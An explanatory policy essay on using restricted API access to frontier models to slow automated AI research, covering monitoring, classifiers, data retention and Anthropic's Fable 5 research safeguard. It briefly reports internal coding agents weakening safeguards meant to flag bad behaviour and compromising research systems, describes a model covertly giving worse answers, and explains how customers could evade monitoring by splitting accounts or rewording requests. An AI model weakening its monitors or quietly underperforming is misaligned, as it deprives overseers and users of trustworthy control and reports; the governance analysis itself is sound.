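# Restricting access to frontier models as a way to control automated AI research

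## What access restrictions on research agents are meant to do

AI companies now use their own AI systems to write code, run experiments and monitor the training of new models. Some people in the industry worry that better AI will produce still better AI faster than anyone can check it. One proposal for controlling this is to restrict access to frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. A company that owns such a model limits who may run it and for what. It keeps the model on its own computers, checks who its customers are and refuses some requests.

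Whether a developer can restrict access to a model depends largely on who holds its weights, the very large file of numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, copy it or train it further. Many developers therefore keep the weights to themselves and sell the use of the model through an API (application programming interface). The customer's program sends a request over the internet, and the developer's machines run the model and return the answer. Because the customer never holds the weights, the developer can refuse the next request. Governance researchers call this kind of controlled interaction structured access. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and they cannot recall the weights after release.

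### A research agent's working day

Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions, an agent carries out tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes users handing over multi-step jobs, which the agent completes by using outside tools, inspecting files, running commands and changing documents. A research agent is an agent used for AI research or engineering. AI research automation is the use of such agents for work that people used to do.

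Suppose a researcher thinks a change to the training recipe will make a model learn more from the same data. To try it, somebody has to write the code and a test that would show an improvement, start a trial run, notice if it crashes, find out why, restart it and plot the results. A research agent can do any of these jobs, and one researcher can have several agents working on different jobs at once. The researcher still picks the idea and decides whether the result justifies a bigger run.

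That division of labour shows up in usage data. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, is a first account of the company's own automation. It sorts the agents' output into six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, technical help and the monitoring of runs had grown a lot, while high-level planning was still a very small fraction. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken because so few people came.

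A research agent consists of a model, surrounding software and computing power. The model reads the situation and picks the next step. The software, often called a harness, passes the model's choices to real tools, stores its notes and keeps it running unattended. The computing power runs both the agent and the experiments it sets up. Access restrictions act on the model, so a laboratory that loses access to the best one keeps its chips and harness and can switch to another model.

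### How much of the work agents do

The most detailed public figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a follow-up published on 18 November. In October, agents working without human help finished an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give the agents, and OpenAI cautioned that those choices may have changed over the period. Some of the improvement may therefore come from researchers learning which tasks agents do well and no longer giving them the others.

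The word "jagged" in the subtitle refers to the differences in agents' success rates across kinds of work, which a single percentage for "AI research" would hide. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run for problems, but at only 25% of jobs writing code for inference and serving, which runs a finished model for its users.

OpenAI also valued its agents' work at API list prices, the rates an outside customer would pay. The median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, up 62% from September and from a little over $600 in mid-August. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day in October. These figures overstate the cost to a company that runs its own models, but an outsider working the same way at the median rate would spend about $600,000 per researcher over a year of 250 working days. Emberson fitted a trend to the company's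 data in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* and got the doubling time in the title, though OpenAI attributes part of the rise to researchers moving to more expensive models.

It is less clear how much this usage speeds up research. Grendel1209 (2026) pointed out in a LessWrong post, *Grendel1209's Shortform*, that the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off while the use of agents soared. The post treats this as a reason to doubt an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models were improving at almost twice their earlier rate and that AI assistance explained most of the increase. One plausible explanation for the plateau is that experiments need chips, and using more agents doesn't provide more of them. OpenAI had warned in September that computing power limits progress and may limit it more as other bottlenecks ease. In *The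 Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that extrapolations from METR's benchmark imply a task length 33 times longer than the length of task that agents complete four times out of five inside OpenAI.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026), found that public models were gaining quickly in the skills that matter for AI research, and that those skills were becoming harder to measure. Agents also seem to be contributing more to research ideas. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers interviewed by OpenAI complained about the agents' judgment and credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

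The November report describes a survey in which OpenAI asked 101 of its employees what they would give up to have frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. When they were asked about computing power instead, the median was 30%. This is weak evidence because the trades were hypothetical and OpenAI sells the agents. Still, it is about the closest thing to a measure of how much a team would lose without access, and it suggests the loss would be large.

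### Why people want control, and three things they want from it

Restrictions on research agents respond to the fear of a feedback loop, in which agents speed up research, the research yields better agents, and those agents speed it up again. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) extrapolates from compounding acceleration and reaches superintelligence within a year, though she calls the extrapolation naive. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, describes three dangers. New capabilities, in biology for instance, could arrive before anyone has built defences against them. Companies could lose the ability to monitor and control their own models. A company whose internal models were far ahead of everyone else's could also gain a dangerous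 amount of power. The report acknowledges that evidence for a general speed-up was still limited in August, and that full automation might only keep progress on its current trend. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shares the concern and has asked for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

People who share these fears can still want quite different things from a restriction, and arguments about access often slide from one to another.

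Some proposals aim to slow AI research at every company, and they succeed if the best model in the world improves more slowly, even if that model is internal to the leading company. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI development through international coordination. Fist and colleagues find the word "pace" vague and propose instead that regulators specify which automated research activities are dangerous and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have reason to move chips and staff away from that activity, towards safety research or towards spreading existing AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reported that Pachocki has looked for a quantity that companies could coordinate around and suggested perplexity,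 a measure of how well a model predicts text.

Others want to slow rivals, and would be happy to see the leader go faster. Fist and colleagues list measures of this kind under the heading of extending the American lead: tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, help for companies against foreign developers who train on their models' outputs, and better protection of weights against theft. The aim is to widen the gap between the leader and the next country or company, which a restriction can do without slowing the frontier at all.

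Another aim is to keep research agents away from actors with weak safeguards, regardless of their nationality or position in the AI race. A careful foreign laboratory would get access that a reckless domestic start-up would be denied. This is the hardest of these aims to administer, because the gatekeeper has to learn how each customer monitors its agents and secures its computers. It also assumes that the gatekeeper's own safeguards are sound. On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training infrastructure after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems. In October the company disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened the safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour.

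These aims can conflict. A developer that withholds its best agent from all customers slows its rivals and keeps the agent from careless users, but it also widens the gap between the AI it has and the AI everyone else has. Fist and colleagues warn about this power imbalance. They ask that any policy avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage. A voluntary restriction could easily fail that standard, since the developer loses revenue that a less scrupulous competitor may gain.

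### Four tests for a chokepoint

The case for access restrictions depends on the claim that frontier models are a chokepoint, meaning a point in a supply chain where a few parties can grant or refuse something that others need and cannot easily replace. Some parts of this claim may hold for a given restriction while others do not.

1. **Few sources.** Only a small number of parties supply the thing, few enough to agree on a rule or for a government to supervise.
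2. **No substitute at hand.** Whoever meets a refusal cannot get something nearly as good elsewhere, soon and at a bearable price.
3. **Visible use.** The gatekeeper can see what people are using the thing for, and can refuse it in time to matter.
4. **A bound gatekeeper.** The rule applies to the party that guards the gate as well as to those who queue at it.

An access restriction can hold back a rival without reducing the restricted activity overall, as happened at the Suez Canal. Egypt alone runs the canal, sees every ship that wants to pass, and can turn any of them away. It kept Israeli ships out for about thirty years, until the peace treaty of 1979. The ban worked against a rival, but it would have been useless for reducing traffic between Europe and Asia, because Egypt's own ships and everyone else's could still pass.

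A government that wants only to slow a foreign competitor can accept restrictions that exempt the companies controlling access, and may prefer them. To slow AI research automation as a whole, the restrictions must apply to those companies too, since the companies that own the best research agents are also among their heaviest users. Keeping out actors with weak safeguards depends most on being able to see how agents are used. This is difficult with research agents because much of what they do well, such as watching a long computation for faults, looks like ordinary computer maintenance.

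A restriction usually delays an activity rather than stopping it. A ship that cannot use the Suez Canal, for example, can sail round Africa and arrive a week or two late. For AI, the delay is the lag between a capability's first appearing in a frontier model and its becoming available by another route. Restrictions also shift resources, as OpenAI found in its own research. On 7 August, it confined work on its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, the chips allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The chips allotted to other models rose by 17.2%, enough to make up about 85% of the loss. Total computing in those workloads barely changed, so the restriction mostly altered which models the researchers worked on. These figures cover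 only one company for one week, and researchers may learn less from an hour of computing on a weaker model than from an hour on Astra.

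## What a developer controls when it serves a model through an API

OpenAI could confine its Astra model in August because it controlled the computers that ran it. A developer that sells a model through an API keeps much of that control while letting outsiders use the model. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this arrangement and set two requirements for it. The developer must stop people from using the system harmfully, whether or not they mean harm, and from getting around its restrictions by modifying the system or building a copy.

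Neither requirement is much use without the other. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing. The developer can also vet its customers, but the vetting is pointless if one of them can give a copy of the model to someone who failed it.

A developer can limit how its model is used through the software itself or through the procedure for granting access. A developer that doesn't want people using its model for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, but this would presumably make the model worse for medical students too. Shevlane suggests instead vetting users and turning away those who want the model for diagnosis. Procedures like this work best when the model stays on the developer's computers, because the developer can then watch for violations and cut off violators.

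Publishing most of a model and holding back the dangerous part is a poor compromise. In Shevlane's example, Microsoft worried that its chatbot DialoGPT would give offensive replies, so it released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but users who found a substitute online could run the whole chatbot.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI had tried a compromise with GPT-2, an early text generator. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI would withhold the trained model for fear of malicious use and release a much smaller one, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August. By then it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained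 a version with 8.3 billion parameters. OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, later that year.

Shevlane doesn't count this as structured access. Model size is a crude control, because a smaller model is generally worse at harmless tasks too, and OpenAI couldn't control any version once people had downloaded it.

In June 2020, OpenAI offered access to GPT-3 only through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the revenue would help pay for research, few organisations could afford to run such large models themselves, and the company could respond to misuse by adjusting access, which it could not do with a model it had given away. Customers had to apply for access. Before an application built on GPT-3 could go live, OpenAI asked how open-ended it was, who would use it and how its makers planned to deal with misuse.

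This control let OpenAI and Microsoft detect state-sponsored hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and disrupt their operations. OpenAI (2024) pointed out that this would have been impossible if it had released the weights, because the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware.

### The path of one request

Suppose a research agent has to find out why a training run crashed. Its harness, running on the customer's computers, sends the provider a request with the instructions, some of the code and the end of the error log. The model replies with a command. The harness runs it and sends the result back in a new request. One repair can take dozens of these exchanges. The provider sees everything the harness sends, but it can't observe the customer's chips, where the experiment runs.

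Each request carries a key that ties it to an account, so the provider knows who is paying, how much and for which model. OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes caps for each organisation and project, which vary by model. It also describes a monthly usage limit that OpenAI approves. A provider can use such caps to slow a customer down without refusing it service. Quotas also make it harder to gather enough answers to train a copy of the model, which is why Shevlane lists them among the defences against reproduction.

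The provider next checks the customer's input with a classifier, usually a smaller model trained to sort text into categories, to detect forbidden requests. The provider decides what is forbidden and can change the rules quickly, and the customer has no say. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used a classifier on Claude Fable 5 to block certain requests for AI research.

If the request passes, the model answers it. The developer chooses which version of the model answers and can retrain or replace that version. Many developers withhold the model's full reasoning, the long text it produces before an answer, as well as its weights, and return only a summary of the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning protects the developer against copying more than it limits a research agent, because the agent can run a command that fixes a crash without seeing the reasoning behind it.

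The provider can check the output before the customer sees it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes holding back the answer to a suspicious user while further checks run. If the answer fails these checks, the user gets nothing. An honest customer waits only a few seconds longer, so a provider can do this even on fairly weak suspicion.

The provider may keep a record of API exchanges after the model responds. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these can include prompts, responses and classifier outputs. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company keeps no API conversations by default, but it requires 30-day retention for its most capable models, such as Fable 5. Anthropic may keep flagged material for up to two years.

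Developers keep records because some misuse is invisible in any single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. Each variation, seen alone, might look like a clumsy question.

Finally, the provider can withdraw access from one user, an organisation or everyone. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and a related, less restricted model, Mythos 5, for all customers. At 5:21 that afternoon it had received a US government directive barring foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), disabling both models for everyone was the only way to comply. The company restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and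 Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Revoking access stops only future requests, however. A laboratory that loses its account keeps the code and bug fixes its agents wrote and the results of the experiments they ran. To slow research, a provider has to refuse the work before it is done. If the provider needs three weeks of logs to recognise a pattern, the laboratory has already done three weeks of research by then.

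### What changes when the weights leave

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, it could not have complied effectively with the June directive, because people who had downloaded them would have kept using the model. Someone who runs a model on their own computers has no account for the developer to limit. They can leave out the classifiers and retrain the model to drop its refusals, and the developer cannot log their use or replace the model with a safer version. A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers may impose rules, but a customer who dislikes them can switch to another host.

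Engineers have looked for ways to keep some control over a model that runs on the user's hardware. Shevlane describes weights that work only with a secret key, and models altered so that further training ruins them. He still considers local copies hard to control, and the developer would have no direct way to monitor how people used them. For a research agent in particular, permission to modify the model is a large part of its value, because a laboratory could train the agent on its own code and experiments.

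### Where the provider sees less

Many businesses reach a model through a cloud company they already use. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, sells models from several developers through its Bedrock service. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that, for models before Fable 5, customers' traffic stayed inside AWS and the developers never saw it. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* says developers cannot access the accounts that run their models. When Fable 5 launched in June, Bedrock customers had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days and have people review them.

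That rule no longer applies. AWS itself now keeps Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days, may review it, and does not share it with Anthropic, according to AWS's *Data retention*. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, and AWS itself may suspend a customer who breaks the terms. Google likewise holds the retained data when it runs Claude on its own platform. AWS may be as good as the developer at spotting abuse, but a customer who uses the same model through Anthropic, AWS and Google leaves logs with three companies, none of which has all of them.

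Resellers create a similar gap. A company that builds a coding assistant on another developer's model may have thousands of users behind a single account. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that such companies label each user with a unique code. Without the labels, OpenAI may have to suspend the reseller's entire organisation to stop one person, which it will presumably hesitate to do to a large customer. Even with labels, OpenAI relies on the reseller to assign them honestly and to keep a blocked user from signing up again.

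Some contracts forbid the provider to keep records. Banks and hospitals often want this arrangement, called zero data retention, in which the provider discards prompts and answers after processing each request. The provider can still check each request as it arrives, but it cannot compare requests later. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. OpenAI addresses this with an automated system that scans records that the customer controls and reports the category and severity of any problem to OpenAI, without the text. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers when it needs to investigate a severe risk.

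Anthropic's version gives the customer more of the monitoring work. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which customers can store the logs in their own cloud accounts and receive warnings directly, without anyone at Anthropic having to review anything. This makes sense if the danger is a stolen password or a rogue employee, since the customer wants to catch those too. It makes much less sense as a control on AI research, because if a company's management has ordered the research, the warnings go to the people who ordered it.

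Even with perfect logs, a provider would have trouble telling whether a customer is automating AI research. A hacker's agent must at some point try to break into something, but an agent doing AI research may send only routine maintenance jobs, which a bank training a model to detect fraud also needs. If a laboratory spreads the jobs over several accounts, the provider has to notice that they are connected before it can work out their purpose.

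### A hundred researchers, one account or a thousand

Serious research automation is expensive, so spending may be a simpler signal of it. If 100 researchers each use $2,400 worth of agents a day, the median inside OpenAI in October, their laboratory spends $240,000 a day. However, splitting the work among more accounts lowers the amount each account spends.

| Accounts | Spending per account per day | Per month of 21 working days |
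|---|---|---|
| 1 | $240,000 | $5,040,000 |
| 10 | $24,000 | $504,000 |
| 100 | $2,400 | $50,400 |
| 1,000 | $240 | $5,040 |

OpenAI would easily notice an account spending $5 million a month, because it would have to approve a usage limit that high and its sales staff would probably know the customer. An account spending $240 a day uses a tenth as much as the median OpenAI researcher and could belong to any small software firm. OpenAI's staff may never notice it, because the company automatically raises an organisation's rate limits as its credit purchases pass set thresholds.

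Running a thousand accounts would be awkward for a laboratory. It would need to open many under false names, and the accounts could still share payment cards, network addresses or passages of the same unusual code. A provider that keeps records and compares them across accounts has a reasonable chance of noticing these links. The chance is lower if some accounts have zero retention and others run through a cloud company. The laboratory could also buy access from one big reseller, where $240,000 a day might go unnoticed in a much larger bill.

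A large bill also does not show what a customer's agents are doing, since a bank rewriting its old software could spend as much as an AI laboratory. The provider can use the amount to decide which customers to investigate, but it then needs their names, their logs or an honest answer from them.

### Which tests API-only deployment meets

API-only deployment comes closer to meeting the test for visible use than any of the other three tests for a chokepoint. A developer that sells directly to a known customer and keeps the logs can see most of what the agents are asked to do, and can refuse the next request within seconds. The developer sees less when it sells through a cloud platform or reseller, or under a zero-retention contract, and these are ordinary ways for large companies to buy AI.

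Keeping the weights back does less to meet the tests about the number of sources and the availability of substitutes. It makes the developer and its cloud partners the only suppliers of one model, but it doesn't stop others from building a comparable one, as more than five groups did with GPT-2 while OpenAI was still deciding whether to release it.

API-only deployment does not bind the developer, which writes the access rules and can exempt its own staff. Shevlane discusses the related objection that structured access concentrates power in developers, and suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the terms. A government can also restrict how a company uses its own models. The June directive also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but let its American researchers continue using them.

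## Blocking requests for AI research: the Claude Fable 5 safeguard

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had sold to the public, and limited how much the model would help outsiders build their own frontier models. Anthropic hid this limit from users at first. After an outcry, it made the limit visible within two days, and the visible limit was still in force in the autumn.

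Fable 5 has the same weights as the less restricted Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of vetted partners. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training one model on another's outputs) would be answered by Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, instead of being refused. Anthropic expected these fallbacks to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions and promised to tell users about each one.

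### The hidden version

The announcement left out a fourth safeguard, against AI research. Anthropic described it on page 13 of a 319-page system card, the safety report it publishes with each major model. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, section 1.5 of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open-weight models, quoted much of the original in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

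Anthropic gave three examples of the work it wanted to hinder: building pretraining pipelines (the software that prepares text and feeds it to the model), work on distributed training infrastructure (which splits a single training run across many chips), and designing machine-learning accelerators (the specialised chips).

Anthropic said it introduced the safeguard because it was concerned about speeding up AI development as a whole, although it admitted it was uncertain how severe the risk was. It was particularly worried about helping other developers build systems as dangerous as its own without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, but Anthropic wanted a measure that would also work on the companies most willing to break those terms.

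Users would see a notice for the other topics, but for AI research Fable 5 would appear to answer as usual while giving a worse answer than it could have. Anthropic named three ways to weaken the answers. Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, for instance by adding an instruction. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning produces a small set of extra weights that the provider can switch on for only some requests.

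*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quoted Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect was negligible for most customers, but it may not have been for the organisations concerned. The safeguard would affect at least 30% of their traffic if they each sent an average amount, and about 3% if they each sent ten times the average.

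Anthropic also expected the interventions to change little else about the model's behaviour, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of what Anthropic called apparent distress in the model. This suggests that making a model worse at one subject without affecting the rest is harder than having it refuse to answer. Anthropic reported that the version it launched showed no more signs of apparent distress than the unrestricted model did.

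Elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be well below its own engineers in AI research. It also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its own AI progress that it could attribute to AI. A research safeguard on such a model is compatible with these findings, since a speed-up well short of double could still help a rival considerably. But adding the safeguard despite them suggests that Anthropic was acting partly on what it expected of later models.

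### The reaction

Researchers found the passage within hours. Goldman (2026) collected the main responses in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Lambert called the loss of access "appalling" and Anthropic "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic itself would keep using the model for frontier research.

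Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, complained that the policy would hurt people applying AI to cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic had not named such work as a target. A team training a model to recognise tumours, for example, seldom needs to design its own chips. But because the safeguard was hidden, he and everyone else had to rely on the company's account of which requests it covered.

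Most of the anger was about Anthropic hiding the safeguard from users. Lambert found the visible filters on biology and cybersecurity annoying but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them. However, he thought that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling the user is misaligned by definition, and he could no longer trust Fable 5 in his own field. He asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, as it did for the other topics. The difference made him suspect that this safeguard had more to do with protecting Anthropic's market position than with safety.

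A hidden safeguard also harms people whose requests it never touches. Anyone who works on AI and gets a poor answer has to wonder whether the model was incapable or the provider interfered. This was awkward for AI safety researchers, many of whom rely on coding agents and train or modify language models. Some couldn't tell whether their projects counted as frontier development, and hesitated to use Fable 5 at all. If the model speeds up research, some work that Anthropic wants done was lost this way.

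Mowshowitz defended the restriction itself, arguing in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic has legitimate reasons to stop others from developing frontier models with its best model, even if some of those reasons are commercial. He considered hiding the restriction a serious mistake, which Anthropic fixed within 48 hours.

A company surely need not help its competitors overtake it, but it is unclear whether the restriction makes anyone safer. Anthropic said it was worried about developers with weak safeguards, but the classifier judges the content of a request, and a request to speed up a training run looks much the same from a careful laboratory as from a reckless one. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* inferred that Anthropic was particularly concerned about rivals in China, though the safeguard, as Anthropic described it,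 applied to everyone.

The safeguard burdens groups without their own frontier models more than it burdens Anthropic's strongest competitors. In June, researchers at OpenAI and Google could use their own companies' frontier models whatever Anthropic decided, but a university group that studies pretraining had no such model. Such groups are a small share of Anthropic's customers, but Lambert argued that they matter for safety because they spread an understanding of AI beyond a few companies.

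### The switch to a visible fallback

By 11 June Anthropic had apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals entirely. Lambert credited the company with moving quickly but said it had not fully repaired the broken trust.

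Anthropic rewrote section 1.5 the same day. The new text keeps the three examples and the reason, but omits the remark about models accelerating their own development and the estimate of 0.03% of traffic. It adds that when a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, Opus answers and the user sees which model responded. Anthropic blocks flagged API requests and returns a code giving the reason, and API customers who want a fallback have to set one up.

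The visible version did not run for long until July, because the June export directive took Fable 5 offline the day after the announcement.

### Why visible safeguards flag more innocent requests

Anthropic explained its original choice as a trade-off. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which would let the company launch quickly with very few false positives (innocent requests that a classifier flags by mistake).

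If the API openly refuses a laboratory's request for help with a forbidden task, the laboratory learns that this version failed and can try another. To catch reworded versions, the provider has to block a wider range of requests, including some innocent ones. If the provider hides the safeguard, the laboratory can't easily tell which of its attempts succeeded, so the provider can keep the blocked range close to what it wants to stop.

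The reasoning is sound, but it depends on the safeguard staying hidden from the people it targets. Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in the system card, so a suspicious laboratory would know to look for weakened answers. A large laboratory could have its own engineers check Fable 5's work on problems they had already solved. That is slower and more expensive than reading a refusal, and a laboratory that had never seen the model at full strength might still miss a slight weakening. A graduate student could hardly run such a test, so hiding the safeguard works best against the people Anthropic was least worried about.

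Hiding blocks also deprives the provider of corrections, because users can report a mistaken block only if they know about it. Without those reports, the provider has less reason to improve the classifier, and it could widen the classifier without anyone outside noticing. In its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests because the reports help it narrow the safeguards. The visible biology safeguard did become narrower. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut that safeguard's blocks by about 85% in August while continuing to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

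A hidden safeguard can slow a rival more than an open refusal can, an advantage that Anthropic did not mention. A laboratory that receives an open refusal can send the same job to another model a minute later. If it instead receives a subtly inferior design, it may spend days of computing on it before discovering the problem. A safety researcher whose request the classifier flagged by mistake would lose those days too.

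When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. One user reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The user had found the work to be of high quality and would not have noticed the switch without the notification.

The system card reports that visible safeguards stopped Fable 5 in 20.9% of trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Opus 4.8 then took over the task. The safeguards involved were presumably mostly the cybersecurity classifiers, since the research safeguard did not yet use a fallback. The rate is more than four times the 5% of sessions given in the launch announcement. That lower figure is an average over all customers, many of whom never work near a restricted topic, so it can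 greatly understate how often safeguards interrupt those who do.

### A hypothetical ten million requests

Even an accurate classifier is wrong about most of the requests it flags when the requests it looks for are rare enough. In a hypothetical example, customers send 10 million requests, of which 1,000 seek help with frontier development. The classifier flags 5,000 requests, including 900 of those 1,000, so the other 4,100 flags are mistaken.

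| Hypothetical requests | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier development | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Everything else | 4,100 | 9,994,900 | 9,999,000 |
| All requests | 5,000 | 9,995,000 | 10,000,000 |

This classifier catches 90% of its targets and wrongly flags only about one innocent request in 2,400. But only 18% of its flags are correct (900 out of 5,000), because innocent requests outnumber targets by almost 10,000 to one. For half the flags to be correct while the classifier still catches 900 targets, Anthropic would have to make it wrongly flag only about one innocent request in 11,000.

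The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common the forbidden requests are. If they were ten times as common and the error rates stayed the same, about 69% of flags would be right. The same classifier would therefore be much more trustworthy if a provider used it on a group of AI companies instead of the general public.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, part of its API documentation, reports low volumes of false positives for the frontier-development category as of September 2026. This could be true if nearly all of the flags are right, but it could also be true of the classifier in the table, which is wrong about 82% of the requests it flags. To distinguish these cases, one would need to know what share of the flags are right.

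An error of this kind gives an innocent user a somewhat weaker answer, which is tolerable, but closing an account because of one flag would not be. A provider that keeps records can do better by counting each customer's flags. A bank might set off the classifier once a month by accident, while a laboratory building a training cluster might do so fifty times a day. Counting flags again raises the problem of customers who split their work among accounts or buy through a reseller.

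Even repeated flags don't establish whether the work is frontier development, because much of that work is ordinary machine learning on a larger scale. A university group with eight chips and a company with ten thousand both need code that divides a training run among chips, synchronises them and recovers when one fails. They may use the same open-source library, and their setups may differ only in a number in a settings file that the agent never opens. Chip design is easier to recognise, but a student designing a small accelerator for hearing aids asks many of the same questions as a competitor of Nvidia. Intent is even harder to judge, because a researcher may build a pretraining pipeline to test whether removing dangerous texts makes a model safer, and the same pipeline would work just as well for training a stronger model. Anthropic concedes in the same API documentation that benign machine-learning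 work can trigger the category.

### What a blocked customer still gets

Because of the fallback, the customer loses only the difference in performance between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's benchmark results from June roughly measure that difference. SWE-bench Pro tests models on problems from real software projects. FrontierCode tests whether models can make changes to open-source programs that pass hidden tests and meet further quality criteria. The FrontierCode scores here are for its Diamond subset. The last column shows GPT-5.5, the OpenAI model Anthropic used for comparison.

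| Test | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 80% | 69.2% | 58.6% |
| FrontierCode (Diamond) | 29.3% | 13.4% | 5.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.3% | 82.7% | 83.4% |

The loss ranges from less than two percentage points on Terminal-Bench to more than half the score on FrontierCode. According to Anthropic's announcement, Fable 5's lead over its other models grows with the length and complexity of the task, so a research agent on a long job probably loses more than a person asking a quick question. On the first two tests, Opus 4.8 was well ahead of GPT-5.5, so a customer blocked in June might have done best to accept the fallback rather than leave Anthropic.

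The safeguard also leaves most of a research agent's work unblocked. Anthropic aimed it at a few kinds of engineering and said it should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research. Unless the classifier blocks other requests by mistake, a laboratory could use Fable 5 for everything else and give the blocked work to its engineers or another model.

However, a fallback can affect requests after the one that caused it. Anthropic checks everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an agent may set off the classifier by opening training code barely related to its task. In the apps, the conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. In the API, if the customer has set up fallbacks, Anthropic may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. One flag early in a job could therefore leave an agent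 on the weaker model for much of the job.

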